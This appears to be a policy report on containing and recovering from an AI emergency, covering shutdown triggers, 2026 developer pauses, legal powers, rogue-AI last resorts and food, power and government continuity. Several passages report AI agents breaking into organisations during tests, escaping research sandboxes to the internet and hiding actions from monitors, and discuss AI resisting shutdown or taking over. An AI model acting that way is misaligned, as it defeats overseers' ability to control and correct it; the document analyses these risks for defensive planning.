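Gruetzemacher compares AI circuit breakers to trading halts and automatic reactor shutdowns. American stock exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13 per cent and ends for the day at 20 per cent. In March 2020, falling prices triggered the first halt on four days, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time.

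A nuclear reactor shuts itself down when its instruments detect a dangerous condition, such as too much power or too little coolant. Control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Designers commonly require two out of three or four sensors to agree, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. An AI circuit breaker could use the same arrangement.

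However, these systems monitor quantities that are easy to measure. No single number shows that AI systems are getting out of control, so regulators would have to choose narrower triggers, such as an unauthorised external connection. A badly chosen trigger can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors hurried to sell before the markets closed, which pushed prices down faster. The rule closed the markets on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then dropped it.

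An exchange also controls all the trading on it, whereas copies of one AI model may run in many companies' data centres and several countries. An AI system might try to defeat the mechanism that stops it, which a share price or a reactor core does not do. The comparison is therefore useful for accidents but of little help in planning for a system that resists.

Reactors also show that stopping a dangerous process may not end the danger. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the working reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. But the fuel kept producing heat, and three cores melted after a tsunami knocked out the power that the cooling systems needed.

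### Removing the threat before restoring service

Containment stops an AI system from doing more harm, but the system may still exist. If officials reconnect the networks while a working copy remains, they face the same threat again, on top of the cost of the shutdown. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate step, threat neutralisation, between containing a system and lifting the containment.

OpenAI's handling of its July incident shows the problem on a small scale. Responders repaired the compromised software but did not deal with the agents that had taken it over, and agents were back on the internet within three days.

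After an accident, neutralisation may only require removing the mechanism through which AI agents were triggering each other. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting the affected computers in a safe mode, with limited functions, until engineers have checked them. A system that resists is much harder to neutralise, because a lack of visible activity doesn't prove that it is gone. The surest remedy would be to leave part of the containment in place indefinitely, or to replace the networks and computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

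If power and networks are both off, officials may be able to restore power first and leave the networks disconnected, which would let hospitals and water systems restart while engineers keep searching. Officials should also decide beforehand who certifies that reconnection is safe. The company that owns the system should not make that decision alone, because it loses money every day that its services are off.

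### What developers stopped in 2026

Developers stopped some of their own work several times in 2026 because of safety concerns. The table lists the main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Pause | What stopped | Trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks; its largest planned training run restarted on 28 August |
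| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | The discovery that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model, the first and longest stage of building one | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment first | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

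OpenAI explained the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources into safety. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting training and barred the models from the internet.

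The company added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That leaves open whether agents could have found one with more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found another weakness earlier in the year, which AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

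Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's latest delay in training a new AI model on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Small-scale research has continued, and the company says it will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January. It has also suspended the public release of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

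These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work within days and accept a commercial cost. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could contain an escaped system. Each company stopped work on computers it controlled, which is the easiest kind of Class 0 measure, and none had to find and shut down copies running elsewhere.

The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Competition makes voluntary restraint harder. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, but Anthropic is trying only 14.

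### Who could order a company to stop

Governments have some emergency powers they might use against an AI system, but legislators designed most of them for other purposes. In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how much of the internet this covers. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders to protect the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency. Such orders would help if an AI system were attacking the grid, but the secretary might struggle to justify using them against a system that was only drawing electricity from it.

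British ministers can have a communications provider's service suspended to protect public safety or national security. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These powers cover networks and models on the market, so neither clearly applies to a model that a developer is testing in its own laboratory.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Amodei now wants American authorities to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks, subject to clear procedures, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That power would fill much of the gap. But a procedure that gives officials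 weeks to consider test results and hear a company's objections would be too slow if a model escaped, so the law would also need to allow emergency orders that take effect within minutes and that the company can appeal afterwards.

Governments also need a practical way to carry out an order. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to install equipment that allows their supply to be cut during a shortage. The same equipment might be useful in an AI emergency, but a data centre with its own generators would keep running unless the order covered those as well. National orders also don't apply abroad. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a widely distributed incident without either getting other countries to cooperate or violating their sovereignty.

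### When a shutdown is worth ordering

Someone with the power to order a shutdown must still decide whether the evidence justifies it. The break-even formula for preparedness spending also works for a single decision. Let *K* be the cost of the shutdown, *L* the loss if the emergency is real and nobody acts, *r* the fraction of that loss that the shutdown would avoid, and *a* the chance that the emergency is real. The shutdown is worth ordering when

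*a* > *K* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a shutdown costs $20 billion and would halve a $1 trillion loss. The shutdown saves $500 billion if the emergency is real, so it is worth ordering once the chance of a real emergency exceeds 20/500, or 4 per cent.

Delaying a shutdown raises the threshold because the shutdown then prevents less of the damage. The threshold also rises if the shutdown is less certain to work, or if it would last longer and so cost more. The figures in the table are invented.

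| Situation | Cost | Average saving if the emergency is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | $20 billion | $500 billion | 4% |
| One day late, when it would avoid a fifth of the loss | $20 billion | $200 billion | 10% |
| Three days late, when it would avoid a twentieth | $20 billion | $50 billion | 40% |
| A week late, when it would avoid a hundredth | $20 billion | $10 billion | Not worth ordering |
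| At once, with a 1 in 4 chance of working | $20 billion | $125 billion | 16% |
| One day late, with a 1 in 4 chance of working | $20 billion | $50 billion | 40% |
| At once, but lasting ten times as long | $200 billion | $500 billion | 40% |

When a government waits for better evidence, the confidence needed to justify a shutdown may therefore rise faster than its officials' own confidence. A shutdown that was justified on Monday may then no longer be worth ordering on Thursday.

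Waiting is sometimes sensible. If one more day of investigation would show for certain whether the emergency was real, officials who waited would avoid a needless shutdown in a false alarm, but would save only $200 billion instead of $500 billion in a real emergency. Shutting down at once is better than waiting when the chance of a real emergency is above 20/320, or about 6 per cent. Between 4 and 6 per cent, an immediate shutdown would be better than doing nothing but worse than waiting a day.

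Gruetzemacher suggests a simpler rule, to use a class of containment once the incident has done about as much damage as the containment would do. This keeps the response in proportion, but it can lead officials to act too late, because a shutdown cannot undo past damage. If the damage doubles every day, an incident that has cost $20 billion will have cost $1 trillion in less than six days. Officials should instead compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it would prevent.

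Acting on a 4 per cent chance is also politically hard. If officials always acted exactly at that threshold, 24 out of 25 shutdowns would be false alarms, each costing $20 billion. Few ministers could order a second shutdown after the first proved unnecessary. Governments can ease this problem by making shutdowns cheaper. If engineers could isolate the suspect computers without closing a whole region's networks, cutting the cost to $2 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.4 per cent.

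The chance of an unrecoverable failure also lowers the threshold. Suppose such a failure would cost $100 trillion, and the shutdown would make it one percentage point less likely if the emergency was real. The expected saving then rises by roughly $1 trillion, and the threshold falls from 4 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. As with budgets, an official should have to explain how the one-percentage-point figure was estimated.

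Similar reasoning can help officials decide when to end a shutdown. Suppose the shutdown costs $20 billion a day, a relapse would cost $500 billion, and each day of searching halves the chance that a copy of the AI has survived. If that chance is 10 per cent, another day of searching avoids an expected loss of $25 billion, so they should continue. At 5 per cent, another day avoids only $12.5 billion, so they should reconnect despite the remaining risk. If they had cut the daily cost to $5 billion by restoring the most important services first, it would be worth searching until the chance was close to 1 per cent.

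### Last resorts against a system that has spread worldwide

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if officials failed to contain an AI system early. He assumes the system has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and the American government. He looks for measures with global reach that the country might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and asks what would have to be true for each to work.

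**Shutting down the global internet** could stop copies of the system from spreading and coordinating, but the internet has no off switch. The government would need control over most of the companies that carry traffic between countries, many of them foreign. It would have more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are headquartered in the United States. But most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown, and Vermeer doubts that a capable AI system would depend on the service. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement, and would probably only slow traffic. People would also lose services that depend on the internet, and responders would have to remove the AI system without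 internet access.

**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse** is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded in space, which can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can know how well it would stop an AI system without trying it, partly because buildings shield the equipment inside them. As an extreme case, Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake these for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulse would also have to harm the AI system more than it harmed people's ability to fight back, which depends on electricity and communications. If officials knew where the system was running, cutting the power to those data centres would do far less damage.

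**Specialised AI tools** might compete with the rogue system for computing power, or find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative. A tool restricted enough to stay under control may be too limited to defeat an unrestricted system, while an unrestricted tool might become a second emergency. The tool could have one advantage, which is the use of whole data centres, whereas the rogue system might have to take computing power wherever it could. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would keep such tools mainly for removing a system after other measures have contained it.

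Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, even if the threat is clear and officials accept enormous damage. Combining them might constrain the system more, but he warns that this could also fail. His assessment is preliminary and based on reasoning about assumptions, not on trials.

His result does not mean that containment always fails. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to particular data centres, and measures that countries had agreed on beforehand. He thinks authorities would have to rely on quick local action of this kind, coordinated with other countries in advance.

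### Could anything stop a superintelligent system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would have no reliable way to stop a superintelligent system. Someone playing chess against a much stronger computer can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, people should not assume their safeguards would hold just because they cannot say how a superintelligence would defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent anyone from building such a system.

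Researchers at RAND reply that even a superintelligence would have limits. Gruetzemacher credits Edward Geist and Alvin Moon with the insight that people don't need to outsmart it if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get around. Vermeer and Heitzenrater similarly argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics, computation and information theory.

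Encryption is one such limit. A common kind of key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all, and greater intelligence would not shorten the search unless the code had a flaw. Physical barriers can work in a similar way. For example, an AI system cannot restart a power station over a network if an engineer has to turn a switch by hand.

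Gruetzemacher suggests building such limits into infrastructure before an emergency. Robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted authorisation from human-controlled computers, with the check built into hardware that software could not override. Every large power station could keep a manual shutdown, and restarting the station could require two people on site. Experts would first have to list every condition that must hold for people to regain control, then find a safeguard for each.

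Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to doubt that this would be enough. Mathematicians have not proved that the codes in common use are free of flaws. Even a perfect code doesn't help if somebody gives away the key, and Gruetzemacher accepts that a system could still persuade people to help it if the technical routes were closed. Experts also can't be sure that their list is complete. If there were 100 ways to take permanent control and each safeguard had a 99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be about 37 per cent.

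The break-ins and escapes of 2026 are some evidence for the pessimists, since agents far short of superintelligence repeatedly got out of environments their developers had designed to hold them. But those environments depended on complicated software with mistakes in it, so the incidents don't show that reliable barriers are impossible to build.

The two sides also have to prove different things. Yudkowsky and Soares can show that nothing could stop a superintelligence only if every possible set of safeguards would fail. The RAND researchers would need every important safeguard in a particular country to hold in order to show that the country is safe, and no country has installed such a set. Neither side has proved its case, but planners can't rely on safeguards that don't exist yet.

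*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if hardening did work against an escaped AI system, the same protections would work against a government, company or criminal using an obedient superintelligence to seize power. They would also protect people from openly available models, which no developer can recall.

Vermeer contributed to both the pessimistic assessment of last resorts and the more hopeful argument about safeguards. The two are compatible because last resorts would be used after a system had spread around the world, while engineers would install the safeguards years earlier. Manual shutdown controls at power stations would also help against human hackers, so a government could justify installing them without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

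## Keeping people alive and restoring services

A shutdown that stops an AI system may also cut off a country's electricity, networks or payments, as could an attack by the system. The number of deaths would then depend largely on how long the services stayed off and what supplies people had stored.

### What stops working, and how soon

Electricity matters most because almost everything else runs on it. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them for less than two days. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City during the blackout, an increase of 28 per cent.

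Longer outages are much worse. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, engineers needed about 11 months to restore power everywhere, and researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died in the first six months. At the same rate, about 300,000 additional people would die in a country the size of the United States. The comparison is crude because the storm also wrecked homes and roads, which an ordered shutdown would not. But Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland, whereas a country that had shut down everywhere would have to rely on other countries.

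Water supplies fail soon after electricity does, because pumps and treatment plants need power. When a freeze knocked out much of the Texas grid in February 2021, more than 14 million people lost their water or had to boil it, and many had no way to do so.

Communications can fail even when the power stays on. In July 2022 the Canadian company Rogers lost its network for about a day, cutting off more than 12 million customers and stopping many debit card payments across the country. Its engineers relied on the same network for their phones and remote access, and they took about 14 hours to find the cause. Anyone who has to restore a network therefore needs a way to communicate that doesn't depend on it.

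People can sometimes improvise payments. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months in 1970, and the economy kept going because shopkeepers and publicans accepted cheques that nobody could clear. They knew their customers and could judge who would be able to pay. A supermarket chain with automatic tills would find this much harder.

Shops can run out of food while warehouses are full. In June 2025 United Natural Foods, which supplies about 30,000 American shops, discovered hackers in its systems and shut down its network to contain them. Shelves emptied, and the company estimated it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. *An approximate dynamic programming approach to food security of communities following hazards* (2018) models a town based on Gilroy, California, after an earthquake. In the model, a household's access to food depends on transport, energy, water and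 open shops, so repair crews can improve access to food as much as deliveries can.

Medicines depend on all of these services. In February 2024 hackers attacked Change Healthcare, which processes prescriptions and insurance claims for much of the United States, and the company disconnected its systems. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care. Some patients, such as those on dialysis, cannot wait for a network to return. Most dialysis patients have three sessions a week, and each session needs electricity and more than 100 litres of treated water.

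The table gives rough figures for how long existing reserves last in a blackout. They vary a great deal between countries and companies.

| Service | Typical reserve | What would extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks | A few hours of battery power | Generators at masts, radios for officials |
| Piped water | Hours to about a day, in tanks and towers | Generators at pumping stations |
| Hospitals | One to four days of generator fuel | Priority fuel deliveries |
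| Payments | Whatever cash people hold | Cards that work offline, paper vouchers |
| Supermarkets | About three days of food | Public reserves, manual ordering |
| Pharmacies | Days to weeks, but less for chilled medicines | Larger stocks, backup refrigeration |

### Why reserves affect the decision to shut down

Reserves also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, as Gruetzemacher argues. Suppose a month-long national shutdown would cost $1 trillion in lost output and prevent $10 trillion of damage if the emergency was real. Without reserves, it would also kill 100,000 people, which adds $1 trillion to the cost at $10 million a life. The shutdown would then break even at a 20 per cent chance that the emergency is real, and leaders should order it only if the chance is higher. If reserves cut the deaths to 20,000, the break-even point falls to 12 per cent, so leaders can act earlier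 and on weaker evidence.

This benefit has limits. Gruetzemacher notes that reserves can influence the response only when a person has to authorise it, and circuit breakers trip without anyone's approval. A government that finds shutdowns easier to bear may also order more of them by mistake. The argument also depends on how leaders would behave, which nobody has tested. The reserve can reassure ministers only if they know about it, so the official who manages it should brief them on how many days it would last.

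Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He adds that medical supply chains and energy need more work, and that losing natural gas in midwinter could be especially dangerous in cold countries.

### Feeding people after industry stops

In 2015 the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce calculated how people might eat for five years if crops failed or something blocked the sun. They proposed foods that don't need fields, such as mushrooms grown on wood and bacteria fed on natural gas, and concluded that these could feed everyone. Their calculations assumed that factories still worked and countries still cooperated. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) also assumes that infrastructure is undamaged. It finds that America's large food reserves would allow time to expand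 production of alternative foods.

An AI emergency would probably cause the opposite problem, with healthy fields and broken industry. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) studied that case in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They point out that most of the alternative foods also need working industry. In their scenario, the world's electricity grids fail and factories stop making fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. They used data from farmland around the world to estimate how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat depend on these supplies, irrigation, machinery and climate, then recalculated the yields with the industrial supplies reduced or gone.

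In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stores, yields fell by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the stores were empty, yields fell by 35 to 48 per cent. Losses reached 75 per cent in some intensively farmed areas, while most African countries lost less.

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, put the later, lower yields into a model of world trade. In the model, most countries lost 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports. A simulated nuclear war that blocked sunlight and reduced yields by a similar amount did more harm to trade, because it hit the biggest exporters hardest.

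Both studies probably understate the danger if infrastructure really did fail worldwide:

- **Farmers may not adapt as the data suggest.** The yield model compares places that use different amounts of machinery and fertiliser today. A farmer who has always worked with oxen has the animals and the skill, but a farmer in Iowa whose tractor runs out of fuel has neither. The model also leaves out improved seed varieties for lack of data, which Moersdorf and colleagues say probably makes the losses look smaller.
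- **Exporters may stop exporting.** Jehn and colleagues assume that a country whose yields fall by 30 per cent cuts its exports by 30 per cent. Governments often keep food at home in a crisis, as India and Vietnam did with rice in 2007 and 2008.
- **Ships and ports may not work.** The trade model covers only the effect of lower yields. It includes neither the wider industrial disruption nor any new trade links that countries might form.

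The assumption about exports can make a large difference to a country's estimated food supply. Suppose a country grows 60 per cent of its grain and imports the rest. If yields fall by 35 per cent everywhere and exporters cut their sales in proportion, the country has 65 per cent of its usual supply. If exporters stop selling, it has only 39 per cent. In either case it could feed more people by giving them grain that normally goes to animals.

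The two studies share two authors, Denkenberger and Florian Jehn, who work with ALLFED, an organisation that promotes preparation for food catastrophes, so it would be valuable to have an unconnected group check the findings. Both studies describe losses that last for at least a growing season. A two-week shutdown that left factories intact would have little effect on the next harvest, and the government's main problem would be getting existing food to people. Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on this research.

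### What a food reserve might cost

Suppose a city of a million people wants to feed everyone for 30 days. Aid agencies commonly plan for 2,100 calories per person per day, which takes about half a kilogram of rice, beans and oil. The prices below are invented but plausible for food bought in bulk, and the food keeps for five years.

| Item | Per person | For a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Food for 30 days | 15 kg | 15,000 tonnes |
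| Initial purchase | $20 | $20 million |
| Storage, per year | $3 | $3 million |
| Replacing a fifth of the food each year, after selling the old food at half price | $2 | $2 million |
| Interest on the money tied up, per year | $1 | $1 million |
| **Total yearly upkeep** | **$6** | **$6 million** |

If the reserve would save 600 lives in a month-long shutdown, its benefit would be $6 billion at $10 million a life. It would then break even if the yearly chance of such a shutdown were 1 in 1,000. Covering all 330 million Americans at the same prices would cost $6.6 billion up front and about $2 billion a year.

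The food also has to reach people in a form they can eat. The city would need 500 tonnes a day, or 25 large lorryloads, and the lorries need diesel from pumps that run on electricity. People can't cook rice and beans without water and a stove. Meals that need no cooking cost several times as much, so a sensible reserve might include only enough of them for the first few days, while the city sets up communal kitchens.

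Medicines are harder to store because patients need different ones and some, such as insulin, must stay cold. Finland requires manufacturers and importers to hold three to ten months' supply of many important drugs. Companies sell the oldest stock first and replace it, so little goes to waste. Switzerland uses a similar system for food, fuel and medicines, which has cost roughly 10 to 15 francs per resident a year.

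### What the United States has planned

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. It covers threats from emerging technologies as well as nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters. It requires the Department of Homeland Security, working with FEMA, to add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs to the government's emergency plans.

The planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure are down, that state and local governments are overwhelmed or barely functioning, and that the armed forces can't help much. These assumptions fit a national AI shutdown well. Most disaster plans assume that an undamaged region can help a damaged one, as the mainland helped Puerto Rico.

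The department also had to assess the risks within a year of the Act and every ten years after that. It published its first assessment at the end of October 2024, about ten months late (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that the department commissioned, lists ways to respond to and recover from each danger. For nuclear war, these include stockpiles of food and medical supplies. For AI, the entry is "not applicable", because it is so uncertain how an AI catastrophe might unfold.

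That is a poor reason to leave the entry empty, because people will be hungry after two weeks without deliveries regardless of why the AI system failed. The uncertainty makes it hard to plan how to stop the system, but much less hard to plan how to feed people in the meantime.

The government does not appear to have published the strategy for basic needs. The Act sets no deadline for it, and the national exercise to test it is due within a year after the strategy is finished, so a delay in writing the strategy also delays the exercise. FEMA's future has also been uncertain. President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026), and a month later GAO, the congressional watchdog, put federal disaster assistance on its list of high-risk programmes.

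### Keeping a government working

Continuity-of-government plans set out who takes over if leaders die or lose contact, where they will work, and which duties they must continue. American federal agencies are supposed to resume their essential functions within 12 hours of an emergency and sustain them for up to 30 days. An early version of the 2022 Act would have required a committee to judge whether these plans were adequate for each catastrophic risk, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final Act dropped this requirement.

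Gruetzemacher is sceptical of such plans, citing the journalist Garrett Graff's 2017 history of the American ones. Cold War planners built bunkers because they worried mainly about bombs, but in an AI emergency the buildings might be intact while nobody could trust a phone call. An AI system that can imitate a minister's voice could order a power station to reconnect. Officials need a way to confirm orders without relying on a voice or face, such as printed codes in sealed envelopes, or a rule that two people must deliver the most serious orders in person.

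Governments also need their records. Since 2017 Estonia has had an arrangement to keep copies of its most important databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, so that the state could keep functioning if it were invaded or attacked. The copies are good protection against an invasion, but a shutdown of European networks might cut Estonia off from them. For an AI emergency, a government should also keep offline copies of its population, property and benefit records at home, and print the few lists it would need in the first week.

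### What households can do

Sweden sent a new edition of its civil defence brochure to every household in November 2024. It advises people to keep enough supplies to manage for at least a week without help, including food that needs little cooking, three litres of water per adult per day, a battery-powered radio, warm clothes and some cash. Switzerland recommends about a week's food and nine litres of water per person. Finland asks people to prepare for 72 hours, but it also has large public reserves, including grain, and shelter space for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. In an AI shutdown, the grain would help more than the shelters.

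Household supplies are useful mainly because they need no delivery. If 60 per cent of the people in the example city could feed themselves for a week, the authorities would have to distribute 200 tonnes of food a day instead of 500 while they organised lorries and kitchens.

The people who most need help are often the least able to store supplies. A family that struggles to buy this week's food can't also buy next week's, and a person on a home ventilator needs electricity. The US Act calls for "non-reliance on government relief", which is reasonable for people who can manage without it. For everyone else, local authorities need a paper list of people who depend on medical equipment or home care, and someone assigned to visit them.

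### Refuges

A refuge could shelter a small group of survivors with useful skills and store seeds, tools and instructions for rebuilding. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway already holds more than a million seed samples. In 2015, researchers withdrew some to replace a collection they could no longer reach because of the war in Syria.

Refuges work best against a pandemic. In 1918 American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and had no recorded deaths from influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa admitted an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its population. In a 2019 study of island refuges, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland as the most promising.

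A refuge that protects people from a pandemic may not protect them from a hostile AI system that stays in control. The system could search for the refuge, cut off its supplies or wait for people to come out, whereas a virus can't search and may die out when it has nobody left to infect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refuge has a 50 per cent chance of keeping out a pathogen and a 90 per cent chance of having enough supplies to outlast it. The refuge then has a 45 per cent chance of working. If it has a 20 per cent chance of escaping an AI system's notice and a 10 per cent chance of outlasting it, its chance of working is 2 per cent.

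Refuges may still be useful in some AI catastrophes. An AI system might help terrorists start a pandemic, or it might destroy the power stations it needed and then stop working. In both cases, the danger could pass before a refuge's supplies ran out. But a refuge is no substitute for stopping an AI system early, and a government that wants a refuge should justify it mainly as protection against pandemics.

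### Restoring power and other services

Engineers have to restart a national grid in stages. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with a few that don't, such as hydroelectric plants, and use these to start others. They add customers gradually so that supply and demand stay balanced, then join the restored areas together. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, Spain had its transmission grid working again in about 16 hours, partly with electricity from France and Morocco. That help would not have been available if the French and Moroccan grids had also shut down.

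Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days, under a standard that takes full effect at the end of 2026. This assumes that the equipment still works. An orderly shutdown should leave it undamaged, but an attack might damage it. Moersdorf and colleagues report that a large transformer takes 12 to 24 months to make. Bernardi and colleagues list redundancy and rapid repair plans among the ways a society might limit the harm from attacks on infrastructure. For the grid, that could mean buying spare transformers and planning how to move them.

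Planners should decide the order of restoration in advance, because every company will claim to be essential. One reasonable order would be:

| Stage | What to restore | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grid control rooms and their communications, and power stations that can start alone | Nothing else can restart without them |
| 2 | Hospitals, water, sewage and fuel depots | People die soonest without these |
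| 3 | Food warehouses, pharmacies, basic phone service and simple payments | Household supplies are running out |
| 4 | Government records, banks and freight | Public reserves will not last indefinitely |
| 5 | Other businesses and general internet access | Most of the economy depends on them |
| 6 | Data centres that run advanced AI | They are the likeliest place for the danger to return |

Gruetzemacher prioritizes government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains, but he assumes the country has prepared well enough to keep people alive in the meantime. A country without reserves would have to restore food and water first and accept slower progress on the rest.

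The last stage will become harder to delay as hospitals, banks and grid operators rely more on AI. A hospital that needs an AI system to schedule operations will want the data centre that runs it restored in stage 2. Planners can avoid this by requiring essential services to keep manual procedures and enough staff trained to use them.

### Restarting computers safely

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the network of the shipping company Maersk and wiped computers around the world. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It could rebuild the system that controlled access to its network only because a power cut had left one copy, in Ghana, offline when the malware struck. Planners should deliberately keep such a copy offline.

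Choosing which backup to restore is difficult if nobody knows when the AI system got in. Last night's backup may contain malicious code, while one from six months ago is more likely to be clean but lacks half a year of records. One solution is to reinstall the software from trusted copies and restore only the recent data, after checking it on isolated machines. Engineers also have to replace every password and digital key that the AI system might have copied.

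They can then reconnect computers in small groups, watching each group before adding the next. Someone would have to design and install the safe mode that Gruetzemacher suggests for AI data centres before an emergency happens, and the owners have little reason to pay for it unless a regulator requires it.

### Ending emergency powers

A government might need to ration food, close networks and take over data centres during an AI emergency. Gruetzemacher argues that a good recovery should preserve people's ability to choose what happens next, so restoring the infrastructure while leaving power in a few hands would be inadequate.

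Emergency powers often outlast the reason for them. France declared a state of emergency after the November 2015 Paris attacks, extended it six times, and moved some of the emergency powers into ordinary law before it ended almost two years later. Extensions would be even easier to defend in an AI emergency, because nobody could prove that every copy of the system was gone.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each renewal of emergency powers should need a larger majority in the legislature, rising to 80 per cent. This would let a government keep powers that nearly everyone agrees it needs, but it would also let a small minority end measures that were still necessary. Legislators would need to be able to meet and vote without the internet, or the government might claim it could not consult them.

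Governments can reduce the conflict by giving different powers different expiry dates. Inspectors might need to keep a suspect data centre closed for a year, but that wouldn't justify letting ministers control the news or postpone an election for as long. Rationing could end once shops had a week's stock again, and restrictions on phone and internet use could end in each region once engineers had checked its network.

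## Testing the plan and keeping it funded

A government can include shutdown orders, food reserves and expiry dates in a plan without being able to implement any of them. Someone has to test which parts would work, and a finance ministry has to keep paying for those parts through years without an emergency.

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for recovering from nuclear war, evacuating people after a reactor accident and cleaning up huge oil spills. The organisations responsible had almost no experience of such disasters and little hope of controlling them, but had to convince regulators and the public that they could. They produced what Clarke called fantasy documents, plans that could not work but reassured people that somebody was in charge.

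The planners may believe their own plans. Clarke describes how they argue from something familiar, for example by treating an enormous spill as a larger version of a small one. AI planners would be doing the same if they treated an escaped system as an ordinary computer virus.

His oil-spill case is Prince William Sound in Alaska, where tankers load crude oil from the trans-Alaska pipeline. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the pipeline, was responsible for the first response to a spill. Its 1987 plan dealt mainly with spills of a few thousand barrels. At the state's insistence, Alyeska added a 200,000-barrel scenario, with a note that such a spill was highly unlikely. Alyeska expected to recover about half of that oil at sea.

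State and federal regulators approved the plan. Yet according to a statement in Alaska Legislature records, everyone who reviewed it had been told that even in ideal conditions, with every cleanup method available, oil from a spill of only a few thousand barrels would reach the shore.

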